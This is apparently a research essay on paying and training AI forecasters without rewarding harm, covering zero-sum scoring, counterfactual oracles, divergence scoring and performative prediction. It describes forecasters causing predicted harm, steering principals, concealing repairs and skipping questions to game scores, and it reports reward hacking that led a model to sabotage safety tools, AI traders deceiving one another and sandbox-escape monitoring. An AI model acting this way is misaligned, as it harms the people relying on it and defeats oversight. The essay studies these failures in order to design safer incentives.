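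For a single dam, the owner can ask independent engineers to estimate the baseline before hiring anyone to reduce the risk. This stops the forecaster from naming a high figure. But the engineers have little evidence, because a dam with a 1% annual risk of failure has a 60% chance of surviving 50 years, so it is hard to tell from a perfectly safe one.

Suppose they settle on a 5% risk of the $1 million harm, so that b is $50,000, and the payment is b − y. If the true risk is 1%, the forecaster expects to gain $40,000 for doing nothing. If the true risk is 10%, it expects to lose $50,000 unless it acts, so it will sign only if it can cut the risk by more than half. A forecaster that knows the true risk will therefore accept contracts for the safest dams and may refuse them for the dams that most need attention.

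A forecaster that already has access to the dam could also raise the engineers' estimate by neglecting the gates until after the inspection, just as a factory could increase its waste before the baseline period ends. And because the harm either happens once or doesn't happen, the outcome will rarely show whether the baseline was too high.

### Harm that the payment doesn't count

Even with a correct baseline, the contract pays only for preventing the harm it measures. The Peterborough bond counted offences committed within 12 months of release and allowed another six months for the courts to convict. A man who committed his next burglary in the thirteenth month counted as a success. Delaying a burglary has some value, but delaying a disaster may make it worse. A caretaker with a one-year contract could patch a dam so that its risk of failure falls from 10% to 1% this year and rises to 30%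 the next. The caretaker earns as much for the patch as for a permanent repair, and the patch probably costs less.

The HFC-23 plants could also start releasing the gas again once they stopped earning credits. After the European Union and New Zealand barred companies from using these credits, Munnings and colleagues warned that the plants might release the equivalent of about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Rudd and colleagues recommend holding back repayment until there is clear evidence of savings. That helps with delays of a year or two, but the forecaster waits longer to be paid, and the contract still doesn't cover harm that appears after its final date.

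A forecaster can also keep a harm out of the record. In Peterborough, only convictions in court counted, so helping a man avoid arrest would have improved the result as much as helping him give up crime. The contract called for including every eligible man, so that nobody could gain from missing data, but the evaluators had to leave out nine men whose offence records were unclear. The provider could not edit the police database as an AI agent might edit its own logs.

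Finally, the forecaster may prevent the harm in a way the principal would object to. The HFC-23 credits encouraged plants to make more HCFC-22, which damages the ozone layer and is also a strong greenhouse gas. A system paid to prevent a dam from failing could empty the reservoir and leave a town without water. The dam's owner could deduct the cost of the lost water from the payment, or require the system to ask before lowering the water below a certain level. In either case, the owner would have to foresee the problem when writing the contract.

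## Designs that leave the forecaster indifferent to the outcome

A dam's owner who pays for prevention has to say in advance what counts as harm, how bad each kind is and which ways of preventing it are unacceptable. Some researchers would avoid this by giving the forecaster no stake in the outcome. They consider this safer than giving it a stake in good outcomes, because a principal who defines "good" wrongly gives the forecaster a reason to work towards the wrong thing.

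In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) argues that using a symmetric scoring rule for AI forecasters spares the principal from ranking all the possible outcomes, which is notoriously difficult. Hudson adds that payment in shares can fail if the outcome changes what the principal values or whether the principal can report honestly. For example, an adviser whose pay depends on how satisfied a company's managers are would gain by changing what satisfies them.

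An indifferent forecaster won't spend anything to prevent harm, and, as with the payout cap, even a small repair contract can make it prefer that the harm happen. Hudson accepts that people would have to prevent the harm themselves, using forecasts they can trust.

A payment that depends only on one report and one outcome can't both draw out forecasts and leave the forecaster indifferent to the outcome, because indifference would require a flat G. The principal therefore has to add something, such as a random choice, a rival forecaster, repeated outcomes or a forecast that nobody reads.

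### Taking every action sometimes

An adviser who forecasts the results of several actions can steer the principal's choice because the principal scores only the forecast for the action it takes. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. A market puts the chance of finishing on time at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%. If the expert corrects only A's figure, the manager hires B and cancels the bets on A, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert also lowers B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert expects to gain 0.01 under the Brier reward.

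Chen and colleagues' solution is for the manager to choose at random, giving every action some chance, and to divide the expert's score by the chance of the action that comes up. If an action has probability d, the expert expects its forecast for that action to earn

d × (expected score ÷ d) = expected score.

The probability cancels, so the expert's total expected pay is the sum of its expected scores for all the actions, as if the manager could try every one. The expert now gains 0.01 for correcting A's figure, whoever gets the job, and loses 0.04 for marking B down to 60%. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, compare the manager to an overworked teaching assistant who grades one question per exam. Students will prepare equally for every question only if any question might be graded and those less likely to be graded count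 for proportionally more.

Suppose a dam's owner can choose between a standard repair, which would leave a 10% risk of failure, and an untested one, which would leave a 95% risk. Only the adviser knows these figures. Under the plain Brier reward, an honest adviser has an expected reward of 0.91. An adviser that falsely puts the standard repair's risk at 96% gets the owner to choose the untested repair and raises its expected reward to 0.9525.

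Now suppose the owner chooses the repair with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and so multiplies the score for the less likely repair by 100. An honest adviser expects 0.91 for the standard repair and 0.9525 for the untested one, or 1.8625 in total. Reporting the false 96% cuts this to about 1.12. If the owner reversed the odds and chose the untested repair 99% of the time, an honest adviser would still expect 1.8625, so its expected score doesn't depend on which repair the owner favours.

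To get this honesty, the owner sometimes has to choose the untested repair. The table shows the cost on a contract worth $1 million per unit of score.

| Chance of the untested repair | Average risk of failure | Highest possible payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | $10 million |
| 1% | 10.85% | $100 million |
| 0.1% | 10.085% | $1 billion |

If a failure would cost $1 billion, a 1% chance of the untested repair adds $8.5 million to the owner's expected losses, several times what the owner expects to pay the adviser. Reducing the chance makes the dam safer but raises the highest possible payment, and Chen and colleagues show that the worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. To find the smallest chance a principal can afford, they take the most it might owe before the payment is divided by the chance, and divide that amount by the principal's budget. If the owner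 pays only for improvements on a starting forecast of 50%, that amount is at most $247,500 for a forecast of 95%, so a budget of $25 million allows a chance of about 1%.

The owner has to leave some chance of choosing the untested repair. Suppose two experts agree about everything except an action that the owner never takes. Both expect the same pay from any given report, so the same report is best for both, and it can't be honest for both. Chen and colleagues use this argument to prove that a market can reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen.

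They also admit that managers prefer to hire the faster developer, and that a promise to sometimes hire the slower one is "simply not credible". If the adviser expects the owner to back out whenever the draw picks the untested repair, it has no reason to forecast that repair honestly. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probability that they will choose each action, and that an AI system would need an enormous amount of training data to learn from actions that are almost never chosen.

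Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, work out which payments suit each way of choosing an action when there is a single expert. In one of their examples, the principal takes each action with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. With three actions, the payments stay between −3 and 3, because an action becomes unlikely only when its forecast chance of success is low. But in the running example, where the options are to leave a risk at 30%, cut it to 10% or raise it to 95%, the principal would cut the risk only 55% of the time, leave it alone 42% of the time and raise it 3% of the time. The expert isn't indifferent under this rule either, since its expected pay rises with each action's chance of success.

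Dividing by the probability removes only the adviser's reason to steer the principal. Chen and colleagues assume that experts affect events only through their advice. If the adviser can also affect the dam directly, the large multiplier is dangerous because, once the draw has picked the untested repair, an adviser that forecast a 95% risk earns $90 million more if the dam fails than if it holds. The design doesn't deal with public reactions to a forecast, and it gives the adviser no reason to prefer the safer repair.

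### Two forecasters whose scores cancel

Hudson's own proposal lets the principal always take the best action. Suppose an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the unit asks for a single figure, a forecaster rewarded by the Brier score does best by reporting exactly 70%, so the patient gets no extra care. This report gives the forecaster an expected reward of 0.87, compared with at most 0.59 for any report that would lead to extra care.

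Asking for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, doesn't solve the problem, because the forecaster can still expect a higher score by lying. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.84, because the patient gets the extra care. A forecaster that falsely claims extra care would push the risk above 90% expects 0.91, because the patient then goes without it and the forecast of 90% for that case is correct.

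Under zero-sum scoring, the unit asks two forecasters and pays each of them its own score minus the other's. If they report p₁ and p₂ for the treatment the patient receives, and the true risk is q, the forecaster that reported p₁ expects

[1 − (p₁ − q)² − q(1 − q)] − [1 − (p₂ − q)² − q(1 − q)] = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The term q(1 − q), which made a predictable death profitable, cancels. A forecaster can gain only by being more accurate than its rival, and when both are accurate, each has an expected payoff of zero whichever treatment is chosen.

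When the forecasters disagree about a treatment, the unit in Hudson's main version believes the more favourable forecast. If one forecaster claims that extra care carries a 95% risk and the other truthfully says 20%, the unit gives the care and the liar expects to lose 0.5625. If both claim 95%, either can gain 0.5625 by switching to the truth. If both make a bad treatment sound good, the unit uses it, and either forecaster could have gained by being honest.

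Hudson proves that when at least two forecasters all know the true probabilities, in every equilibrium the principal takes the action it would choose with full information and gets an accurate forecast of the result. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this whatever the principal's preferences.

A forecaster can lie about untaken actions without penalty unless the lies are large enough for a rival to exploit. A principal that wants honest forecasts for several actions can choose among them at random, without ever having to include a disastrous one. It can also search a long list efficiently by comparing one half with the other, keeping the better half, and repeating. A reservoir manager with 1,024 possible water levels can find the best one this way in ten comparisons.

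The assumption that the forecasters know the same things is essential. Suppose the principal can leave a risk alone, try to cut it, or take an option that would actually raise it to 95%. A badly informed forecaster puts the risk at 50% under the first two options and 45% under the third. If a better-informed rival reports honestly, the principal cuts the risk to 10% and the rival earns 0.16. If the rival instead claims that the risk is 60% under the first two options, the principal relies on the other forecaster and takes the third, and the rival earns 0.25. A better-informed forecaster can therefore profit by letting the principal act on another forecaster's mistake.

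Two copies of one AI model would have the same information. But if they always give identical answers, they always score zero, whether or not they are honest, so a copy gains from honesty only if it treats the other's answer as fixed. The assumption of equal information also conflicts with paying for research. Research that moves a 30% belief to 10% or 90% earns 0.12 on average against a rival that stays at 30%, as much as under the Brier reward, but it leaves the two forecasters with different information, which undermines the guarantee.

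A secret action creates an information gap too. Suppose both forecasters expect a 30% risk, and one of them can change the risk before reporting without the other noticing. That forecaster has the same incentives as a trader who finds a market forecast at 30%, and gains far more by raising the risk to 95% than by cutting it to 10%. If the other forecaster notices the change and adjusts its forecast, raising the risk and cutting it both earn zero.

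Zero-sum scoring can also stop a forecaster from profiting by manipulating the public, if the principal publishes one forecast and keeps the other sealed. When the published figure doesn't match the risk it produces, the forecaster with the sealed forecast wins by reporting the actual risk. The newspaper AI, which could publish a bank run risk of either 10% or 90% and be accurate, would then gain nothing by choosing 90%, but it would have no reason to choose 10% either.

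Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight background variables. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities, and a simulated principal favoured the actions with the better forecasts. Hudson deliberately encouraged steering by including each forecast's effect on the principal's choice in the training.

Networks trained without a rival became the most accurate about the actions the principal took, because they learned to push the principal towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the principal's results levelled off early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy improved both for the actions taken and across all eight, and the principal's results kept getting better.

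Hudson then took networks that had already learned to steer and made two slightly different versions of each compete. This reduced the steering faster and further than removing the incentive to steer. Hudson has offered two explanations, both guesses. An earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024), suggested that the principal took a wider range of actions during training. The published version suggests that small differences between the forecasts give the more accurate network a reason to get an action chosen.

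The simulated principal had some chance of taking any action, so these experiments don't directly test a principal that always takes the best one. Results changed little when Hudson restricted the choice to the better half of the actions. The two competing forecasters also came from the same network, so neither could have much information that the other lacked.

### What the rivalry adds to payment in shares

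Oesterheld, who developed decision scoring rules with Conitzer, has questioned how much zero-sum scoring adds to them. In an online exchange with Hudson, Oesterheld pointed out that a principal with two forecasters can divide the work between them. One recommends an action and receives a share of the result, while the other forecasts that action's outcome and receives an ordinary accuracy score. The principal gets the best action and a full forecast, even if the two forecasters know different things.

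Hudson replied that zero-sum scoring doesn't require the principal to specify its utility function. Oesterheld answered that payment in shares doesn't require the principal to specify it in advance either, since the principal only has to judge the outcome that occurs. Under zero-sum scoring, the principal has to compare entire forecasts, which cover many outcomes that will never happen. This may be harder and may reward forecasters for making an action look good. Hudson thought it safer for a person to choose after seeing the full forecasts than for a formula to determine the choice. But Oesterheld noted that an adviser paid in shares can also supply full forecasts and leave the choice to the principal.

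Oesterheld later identified one clear advantage of Hudson's method, but did not consider it very important. The method works for principals whose preferences can't be expressed as maximising an average, such as a company that rejects any plan with more than a 1% chance of bankruptcy, whatever the expected profit.

The adviser with shares has a reason to prevent harm, and an equally strong reason to make the principal record a good result. Under zero-sum scoring with the Brier reward, by contrast, a forecaster gains 2(p₁ − p₂) from harm, which is zero when the forecasts agree. Neither forecaster then gains from the harm, from preventing it or from falsifying the record.

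### Paying for error alone

A principal with only one forecaster can estimate q(1 − q) from outcomes and subtract it from the score. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring forecasters on the remainder, which they call the divergence between the forecast and the probability that results from it. For the Brier score, the divergence is (p − q)². A forecaster penalized by this amount expects to lose nothing if its forecast is accurate, whether the risk is 10%, 30% or 95%.

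The principal never observes q, and a single outcome isn't enough to estimate the penalty. Any payment based on one outcome has an expected value that is a straight line in q, whereas (p − q)² is a curve. Two outcomes are enough, if they are independent and have the same risk. The principal can charge

(p − y₁)(p − y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. Each bracket averages p − q, so the product averages (p − q)².

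Suppose a forecaster gives each of two identical pumps a 30% chance of failing. It pays 0.49 if both fail and 0.09 if neither does, and receives 0.21 if exactly one fails. If the true risk is 30%, the forecaster breaks even on average.

This is the simplest case of Boeken and colleagues' estimator. With n outcomes, of which a fraction f are harms, the penalty is

(f − p)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1).

The left term compares the forecast with the observed frequency, and the correction on the right removes the part of the gap that chance alone would produce. With one outcome, the correction becomes zero divided by zero, so a principal choosing among several actions needs at least two outcomes for each action it scores. More outcomes make the payments less noisy but don't change the incentive. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this one doesn't require the principal to know how likely it was to take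 each action.

Divergence scoring removes the profit from all three kinds of influence when the forecaster knows the true risk and plans its report and action together. In the running example, the system's expected payoff is zero whichever option it chooses. An adviser gains nothing by steering the principal to a more predictable action, but it also isn't penalized for misleading the principal about an action nobody takes. The blackout forecaster does best by reporting about 43%, the only figure that stays accurate after people react to it.

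The guarantee is weaker for a forecaster that doesn't know the true risk. If it thinks the pumps' risk is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, it reports 30% and expects a penalty of 0.04. It would avoid the penalty by sabotaging every pump and forecasting certain failure. Making every pump safe would avoid the penalty just as well, but the payment gives it no reason to prefer making them safe.

The outcomes must also be independent. If a single flood would destroy two dams or spare both, an accurate forecast of 30% has an expected penalty of q(1 − q) = 0.21, the same as without the correction, so the forecaster again gains by making the outcome certain. The correction also can't be applied to a harm that can happen only once, because there is no second outcome.

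Divergence scoring can give a forecaster a reason to resist prevention. Suppose the forecaster reports a 95% risk for each of several pumps and then finds a repair that would cut the risk to 10%. The repair would raise its expected penalty from zero to about 0.72, so the forecaster would gain by concealing it. The principal can avoid this by accepting a revised forecast before the outcomes are known, but that only makes the forecaster indifferent to the repair.

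### Scoring the forecasts nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from much more pessimistic assumptions. Its forecaster is an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. The paper assumes that the oracle is intelligent enough to find an answer that would get its readers to release it, and that it values release above everything else.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, a random draw decides whether anyone will ever read the oracle's answer. Usually people do, but only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, which they call an erasure, and an automated process waits for the event and scores the forecast. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it has nothing to gain from writing a persuasive one.

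The oracle therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads the forecast, which is why Armstrong and O'Rourke call it a counterfactual oracle. For the blackout, it reports 60%, the risk without a warning, even though publishing that figure cuts the risk to 36%. The published figure is then too high for that afternoon, but it is useful to someone deciding whether to save power because it shows the risk if no forecast is published.

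Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody read the forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people read it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network forecast 6. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that nobody read, but not on those that people did. Under this formula, a forecast of 25 for the most profitable company, which is correct if nobody reads it, is 7.5 too low once people do.

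Erasures make the principal miss some warnings. If a city hides one blackout forecast in 100, the risk of a blackout on the afternoons with hidden forecasts is 60% instead of 36%, which adds about one blackout for every 400 forecasts. If a flood could submerge a valley, hiding even one warning may be unacceptable. Making erasures rarer would hide fewer warnings, but it would also slow the oracle's training, because the oracle learns only from erasures.

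The principal must be able to check the answer without reading it. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. The principal also cannot respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, because the original oracle could foresee this and forecast a world in which people read the other oracle's answer. The same problem could arise if two organisations asked similar oracles about the same event and hid their answers on different days, since each oracle would learn from a world that the other had influenced.

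The design removes the reward for steering the principal and for provoking a public reaction, but not the reward for acting directly. If the oracle in the running example could change the risk itself, the plain Brier reward would still apply whenever an erasure occurred. With a 1% chance of erasure, the oracle would expect 0.009525 from raising the risk to 95% and 0.0091 from cutting it to 10%. The difference is only $425 on a $1 million contract, so a small cost of acting would outweigh it, but if acting is free, the oracle still does best by causing the harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assuming that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers.

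## Training an AI forecaster on these payoffs

Every design so far assumes that the forecaster wants to be paid. People usually do, but whether an AI system does depends on how it receives the payment, and with some methods a no-harm bonus has no effect.

If an AI agent earns $10,000 on a prediction market, the money goes to the account's owner and doesn't change the model that placed the bets. The money is therefore an incentive for the owner, who picks the model, writes its instructions and decides which systems it can reach. A training reward is used to change the model itself. After each forecast, a program computes the reward and adjusts the model's internal settings so that whatever led to high rewards becomes more common. An owner can use market profits as the training reward, or can just describe the payoff in the model's instructions and hope that the model acts on it.

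### AI forecasters in late 2026

The strongest forecasting systems are usually language models with specialised software around them. Cassi AI's system, which led the ForecastBench leaderboard in July 2026, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters the results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs live tournaments for such systems, and most winners in its *FutureEval* average several forecasts, correct them for past miscalibration and limit extreme probabilities. Some companies also train their own models. Lightning Rod (2026) offers a small one that runs on a single graphics chip and can be trained for a particular field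 at a customer's request.

When a system is built from ready-made models, the score may influence only the people who build it. They keep what did well and drop the rest.

These systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people selected for their exceptional records. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between the best systems and the superforecasters, though its human forecasts dated from 2024. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that the newer systems and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions. Hatch has a financial stake, since his company, Good Judgment, certifies superforecasters and owns the trademark.

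In the summer of 2026, Metaculus's ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, but it was now so small that chance could easily explain it. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

Market prices are harder to beat. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, Dominus (2026) looked at how 527 forecasters did on questions where they had been shown a market price. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

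When a forecaster can act, the relevant skill is predicting what an action would change, and AI systems are weaker at this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters. A system that can't predict the effects of its actions can't plan to cause harm for a payoff. But it could still learn by trial and error to cause harm, without understanding why this raises its payoff.

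People have also begun to publish AI forecasts that others may act on. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) puts the probabilities and reasoning of three commercial systems next to those of experts and the Metaculus community. Such a forecast has a little more influence over events as more people read it.

### The Predict-O-Matic

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski wrote a short story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine that is designed to be accurate and ends up interfering with the world. The forecaster Nuño Sempere quotes it in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*. One worry in the story is that predictions about the stock market will fulfil themselves. Another is that accuracy favours a dull and terrible future. The narrator describes George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever as "a nice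 reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error."

The story also describes how a predictor might acquire aims. A cluster of connections inside the machine begins to think strategically. It sometimes distorts an answer to serve its own aims, but the learning algorithm keeps it because its good predictions outweigh the small errors this causes.

Sempere looked for real cases and found one from 2017, when an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica put the singer Kid Rock ahead of US Senator Debbie Stabenow. The price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. Reporters traced the poll to a chat room for users of the betting site PredictIt, where somebody claimed to have started the firm. Anyone who knew that the poll was fake could have bought these bets cheaply, although Delphi Analytica denied in a statement that this was the purpose.

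In the summer of 2014, a forecast projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody did anything more. People later credited it with prompting the international response that kept the epidemic far smaller. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) uses Ebola to argue that the forecast that minimises deaths may not be the most accurate one. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 95% chance and the warning averts it. The Brier reward is then about 0.10, when it would have been almost 1 if the catastrophe had happened. A full no-harm bonus raises the reward for the averted catastrophe to 1.10, which is more than the forecaster would get if it happened. The real Ebola forecast, however, was conditional on inaction, so the smaller epidemic didn't prove it wrong.

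The most important worry here is that prediction could lead to oppression that makes the world more predictable, but this is also the worry for which Sempere has the least evidence. His main example is governments that imposed permanent surnames so that they could count, tax and conscript people more easily, and he asks readers for more cases of prediction making the world more predictable. In that example, as with the polls, humans did the interfering and knew what they stood to gain.

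A trained predictor might cause the outcomes it predicts without anyone noticing, because a self-fulfilling prediction produces no error to investigate. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, a 2014 paper on models that cause the behaviour they predict, proposes a test in which the operator makes small random changes to the system's output and checks whether later observations change too. The paper describes a pilot on a predictive system in a search engine.

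The operator of the blackout forecaster, whose warnings make people save power, could randomly choose to publish 43% on some hot afternoons and 53% on others. Publishing the higher figure would lower the risk of a blackout by four percentage points. The operator would need about 2,400 afternoons of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. A search engine gathers that many observations very quickly, but a city with 30 hot afternoons a year would need 160 years.

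### What training does with the outcome

Whether a model learns to influence events depends heavily on how its developer trains it. The simplest method uses a file of past questions, each with the information available at the time and the answer, y. The model outputs a probability p, and training adjusts the model to reduce the penalty (p − y)². The penalty changes with p at a rate of 2(p − y), which has no term for any effect of p on y because y is already in the file. If the harm followed on 30% of similar occasions, the model learns to predict 30%.

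A no-harm bonus has no effect when the model is trained only on past questions. It adds B(1 − y) to the reward, and since the model can't change y, the bonus is the same whatever the model forecasts. This training therefore gives the forecaster no reason to cause harm, and the bonus can't give it a reason to prevent harm.

In reinforcement learning on live events, the system acts and reports a forecast, the event happens or doesn't, and the training program makes whatever the system did more frequent if the reward was high. The reward depends on the event, so it includes any effect the system's action had on the event. Training can therefore teach the system to influence events even if the system doesn't know that doing so raises its reward.

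A toy model shows how this could happen with the system that can leave a risk at 30%, cut it to 10% or raise it to 95%. Suppose it starts by leaving the risk alone 89.9% of the time, cutting it 10% of the time and raising it 0.1% of the time. Each round of training multiplies the frequency of each option by e raised to the power of its expected Brier reward (0.79 for leaving the risk alone, 0.91 for cutting it and 0.9525 for raising it), then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%.

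| Rounds of training | Leaves the risk alone | Cuts it to 10% | Raises it to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 6.6% | 88.6% | 4.8% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 98.0% |

A developer who checked after 40 rounds would see the system mostly preventing the harm. The worse option has only a slightly higher payoff than prevention and starts out rare, so it takes much longer to become the most common choice. With a full bonus, it never becomes the most common choice, and after 40 rounds the system cuts the risk more than 99.9% of the time.

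In real training, rewards are noisy because each event either happens or doesn't, so a difference as small as 0.0425 is hard to detect. Developers also train language models to refuse to do harm, and a model that never tries to raise the risk can't learn that doing so increases its reward. This protection depends on the model refusing reliably, and it may not refuse an action it doesn't recognise as harmful.

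Even training on past questions can reward influence indirectly. If a company trains ten versions this way and keeps the one with the best live results, it favours a version whose forecasts happen to push events towards the outcomes they predict. This effect is probably tiny with ten versions and little influence, but it would grow if the company repeated the selection many times while its forecasts moved markets.

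Judging a forecaster by its average score can also give it a reason to skip questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier penalty, and whose average is currently p(1 − p), should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if it knows that probability exactly. A system with an average penalty of 0.09 would answer only when the risk is below 10% or above 90%. If its average included the full bonus and stood at 1.81, it would answer only when the risk is below 10%. In either case, it would skip a question about a dam with a 30% chance of failing. The developer can avoid this by deciding which questions the system must answer.

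### Training towards accurate forecasts

A system can learn from live events without being rewarded for influencing them. Oesterheld and colleagues describe several methods that choose the forecast while treating the resulting risk as fixed. If f(p) is the risk after a forecast of p, they call a forecast p* performatively stable when no other forecast earns a higher expected score with the risk held at f(p*). Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only reporting the actual risk earns the highest expected score, so p* must equal f(p*). A stable forecast is therefore a fixed point, which means it is accurate even after people react to it.

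A developer can reach a stable forecast by retraining repeatedly. The blackout forecaster first announces 60%, and people save enough power to cut the risk to 36%. The developer retrains it on those afternoons, so it announces 36%. People relax and the risk rises to 45.6%. The next forecasts are 45.6%, 41.8% and 43.3%, and they settle at about 42.9%. Reinforcement learning on the same afternoons would lead to a different forecast, because it compares the total reward from each announcement, including the announcement's effect on the risk.

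| Training method | Forecast without a bonus | Forecast with B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Past afternoons with no published forecast | 60% | 60% |
| Repeated retraining on live afternoons | 43% | 43% |
| Reinforcement on live afternoons | 44% | 56% |

Regret minimisation can also lead to accurate forecasts. Regret is the gap between what a forecaster earned and what it could have earned with a better policy. Oesterheld and colleagues find that, with their version of regret, it stays small relative to the number of forecasts exactly when prediction error does. If the forecaster announces 56% on 1,000 afternoons and blackouts occur on 38% of them, announcing 38% would have earned about 32 points more on the same outcomes. After 2,000 such afternoons, the regret would be twice as large. The bonus doesn't affect the comparison, because both policies would have collected it on the same days. If the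 developer instead lets the outcomes change with the policy, the forecaster minimises regret by exploiting its influence, so it exaggerates again.

None of these methods chooses a good fixed point over a bad one. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each prove accurate. With repeated retraining, a model that starts below 60% moves to 10%, while one that starts above 60% moves to 90%. A high starting forecast may therefore lead to a run, even though the model isn't optimizing for one.

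Retraining may also never produce a stable forecast. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%, so no forecast can be accurate. A forecaster retrained after each wave would put the chance at 100%, and few cases would follow. It would then put the chance at 0%, many cases would follow, and the cycle would repeat.

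Since the bonus doesn't affect a forecast trained in this way, a developer could train reports and actions separately. The developer would train the reports for accuracy, with outcomes held fixed, and reward the actions only when no harm occurred. In the running example, cutting the risk earns the highest action reward, so the blackout forecaster learns to prevent the harm and still reports 43%. This resembles Oesterheld's suggestion to Hudson that one forecaster should hold shares while another is paid for accuracy. Separating the two is harder inside a single model, because training its actions can also change its reports. A published report is also an action, so the developer would have to make sure the no-harm reward isn't used to train it.

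### AI agents that trade

In May 2026 the brokerage Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts, according to Galanis (2026). That paper, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tests whether such agents can pool what they know by trading, which is the main reason to run a prediction market.

Each market had three AI traders and a security that paid 0 or 1. Each trader received private information, and together the three had enough to work out which it would pay. They traded in turn under a market scoring rule. Galanis varied the difficulty of the puzzle, the starting price, the number of rounds, whether traders could post messages, and whether their instructions told them to consider only the current round or all their future rounds as well. In January 2026, eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, traded in 1,772 markets.

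In the two easiest puzzles, the median market gave the correct answer a probability of almost 1. In the third it gave 0.73. In the hardest, a version of a puzzle in which people have to reason about what others can infer about them, it gave 0.5, no better than guessing. In April Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better on the three easier puzzles but not on the hardest, where their markets stayed near 0.5 instead of giving a wrong answer a high probability. Stronger models have come out since.

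Telling the agents to think ahead changed neither the accuracy of prices nor the way the agents communicated. Economic theory predicts that accuracy wouldn't change, because selfish traders in these markets should reveal the truth with or without foresight. The unchanged communication suggests that the agents weren't planning. They became franker in rounds 3, 6 and 9, as if each were the last round, even in markets that all lasted nine rounds. A no-harm bonus that appears only in a model's instructions might also do little, at least for models like those in the January markets.

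The agents held information back. In 99% of markets, their public messages were shorter on average than their private notes. When Galanis told a new set of agents what had worked in earlier markets, prices did not become more accurate, but the agents deceived one another more. That is a bad result for a principal who hopes AI traders will reveal a danger.

The traders couldn't change what the security paid, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would cause an event to win a bet. Galanis also cites simulations by Dou and colleagues that are slightly more relevant, because trading programs rewarded for profit learned, through reinforcement learning, to change the market as well as predict it. The programs colluded, and the market became less competitive and less efficient.

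### Models that go after the score

AI systems sometimes get a high score in a way their developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For an agent with a no-harm bonus, the obvious way to cheat is to hide the harm. Sempere and Lawsen describe another way to cheat on platforms that score forecasters against each other. A forecaster can open many fake accounts and use them to make bad forecasts on the questions it has answered, so that its own forecasts look better.

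Training that rewards cheating can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a paper that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2025 about an experimental model trained on real coding tasks. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. If training on forecasting has the same effect, a badly designed bonus could lead to similar behaviour as well as false entries in a log.

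A principal might omit the bonus because the system has no permission to touch the dam, but this is safe only if the system can't get around its restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

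The company also ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent evaluations. In the evaluations that used its own sandbox (a closed test environment), it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside systems. Models had exploited mistakes in how people had set up the sandboxes, but without compromising any outside system. A forecaster might likewise reach the sluice gates through a wrong setting.

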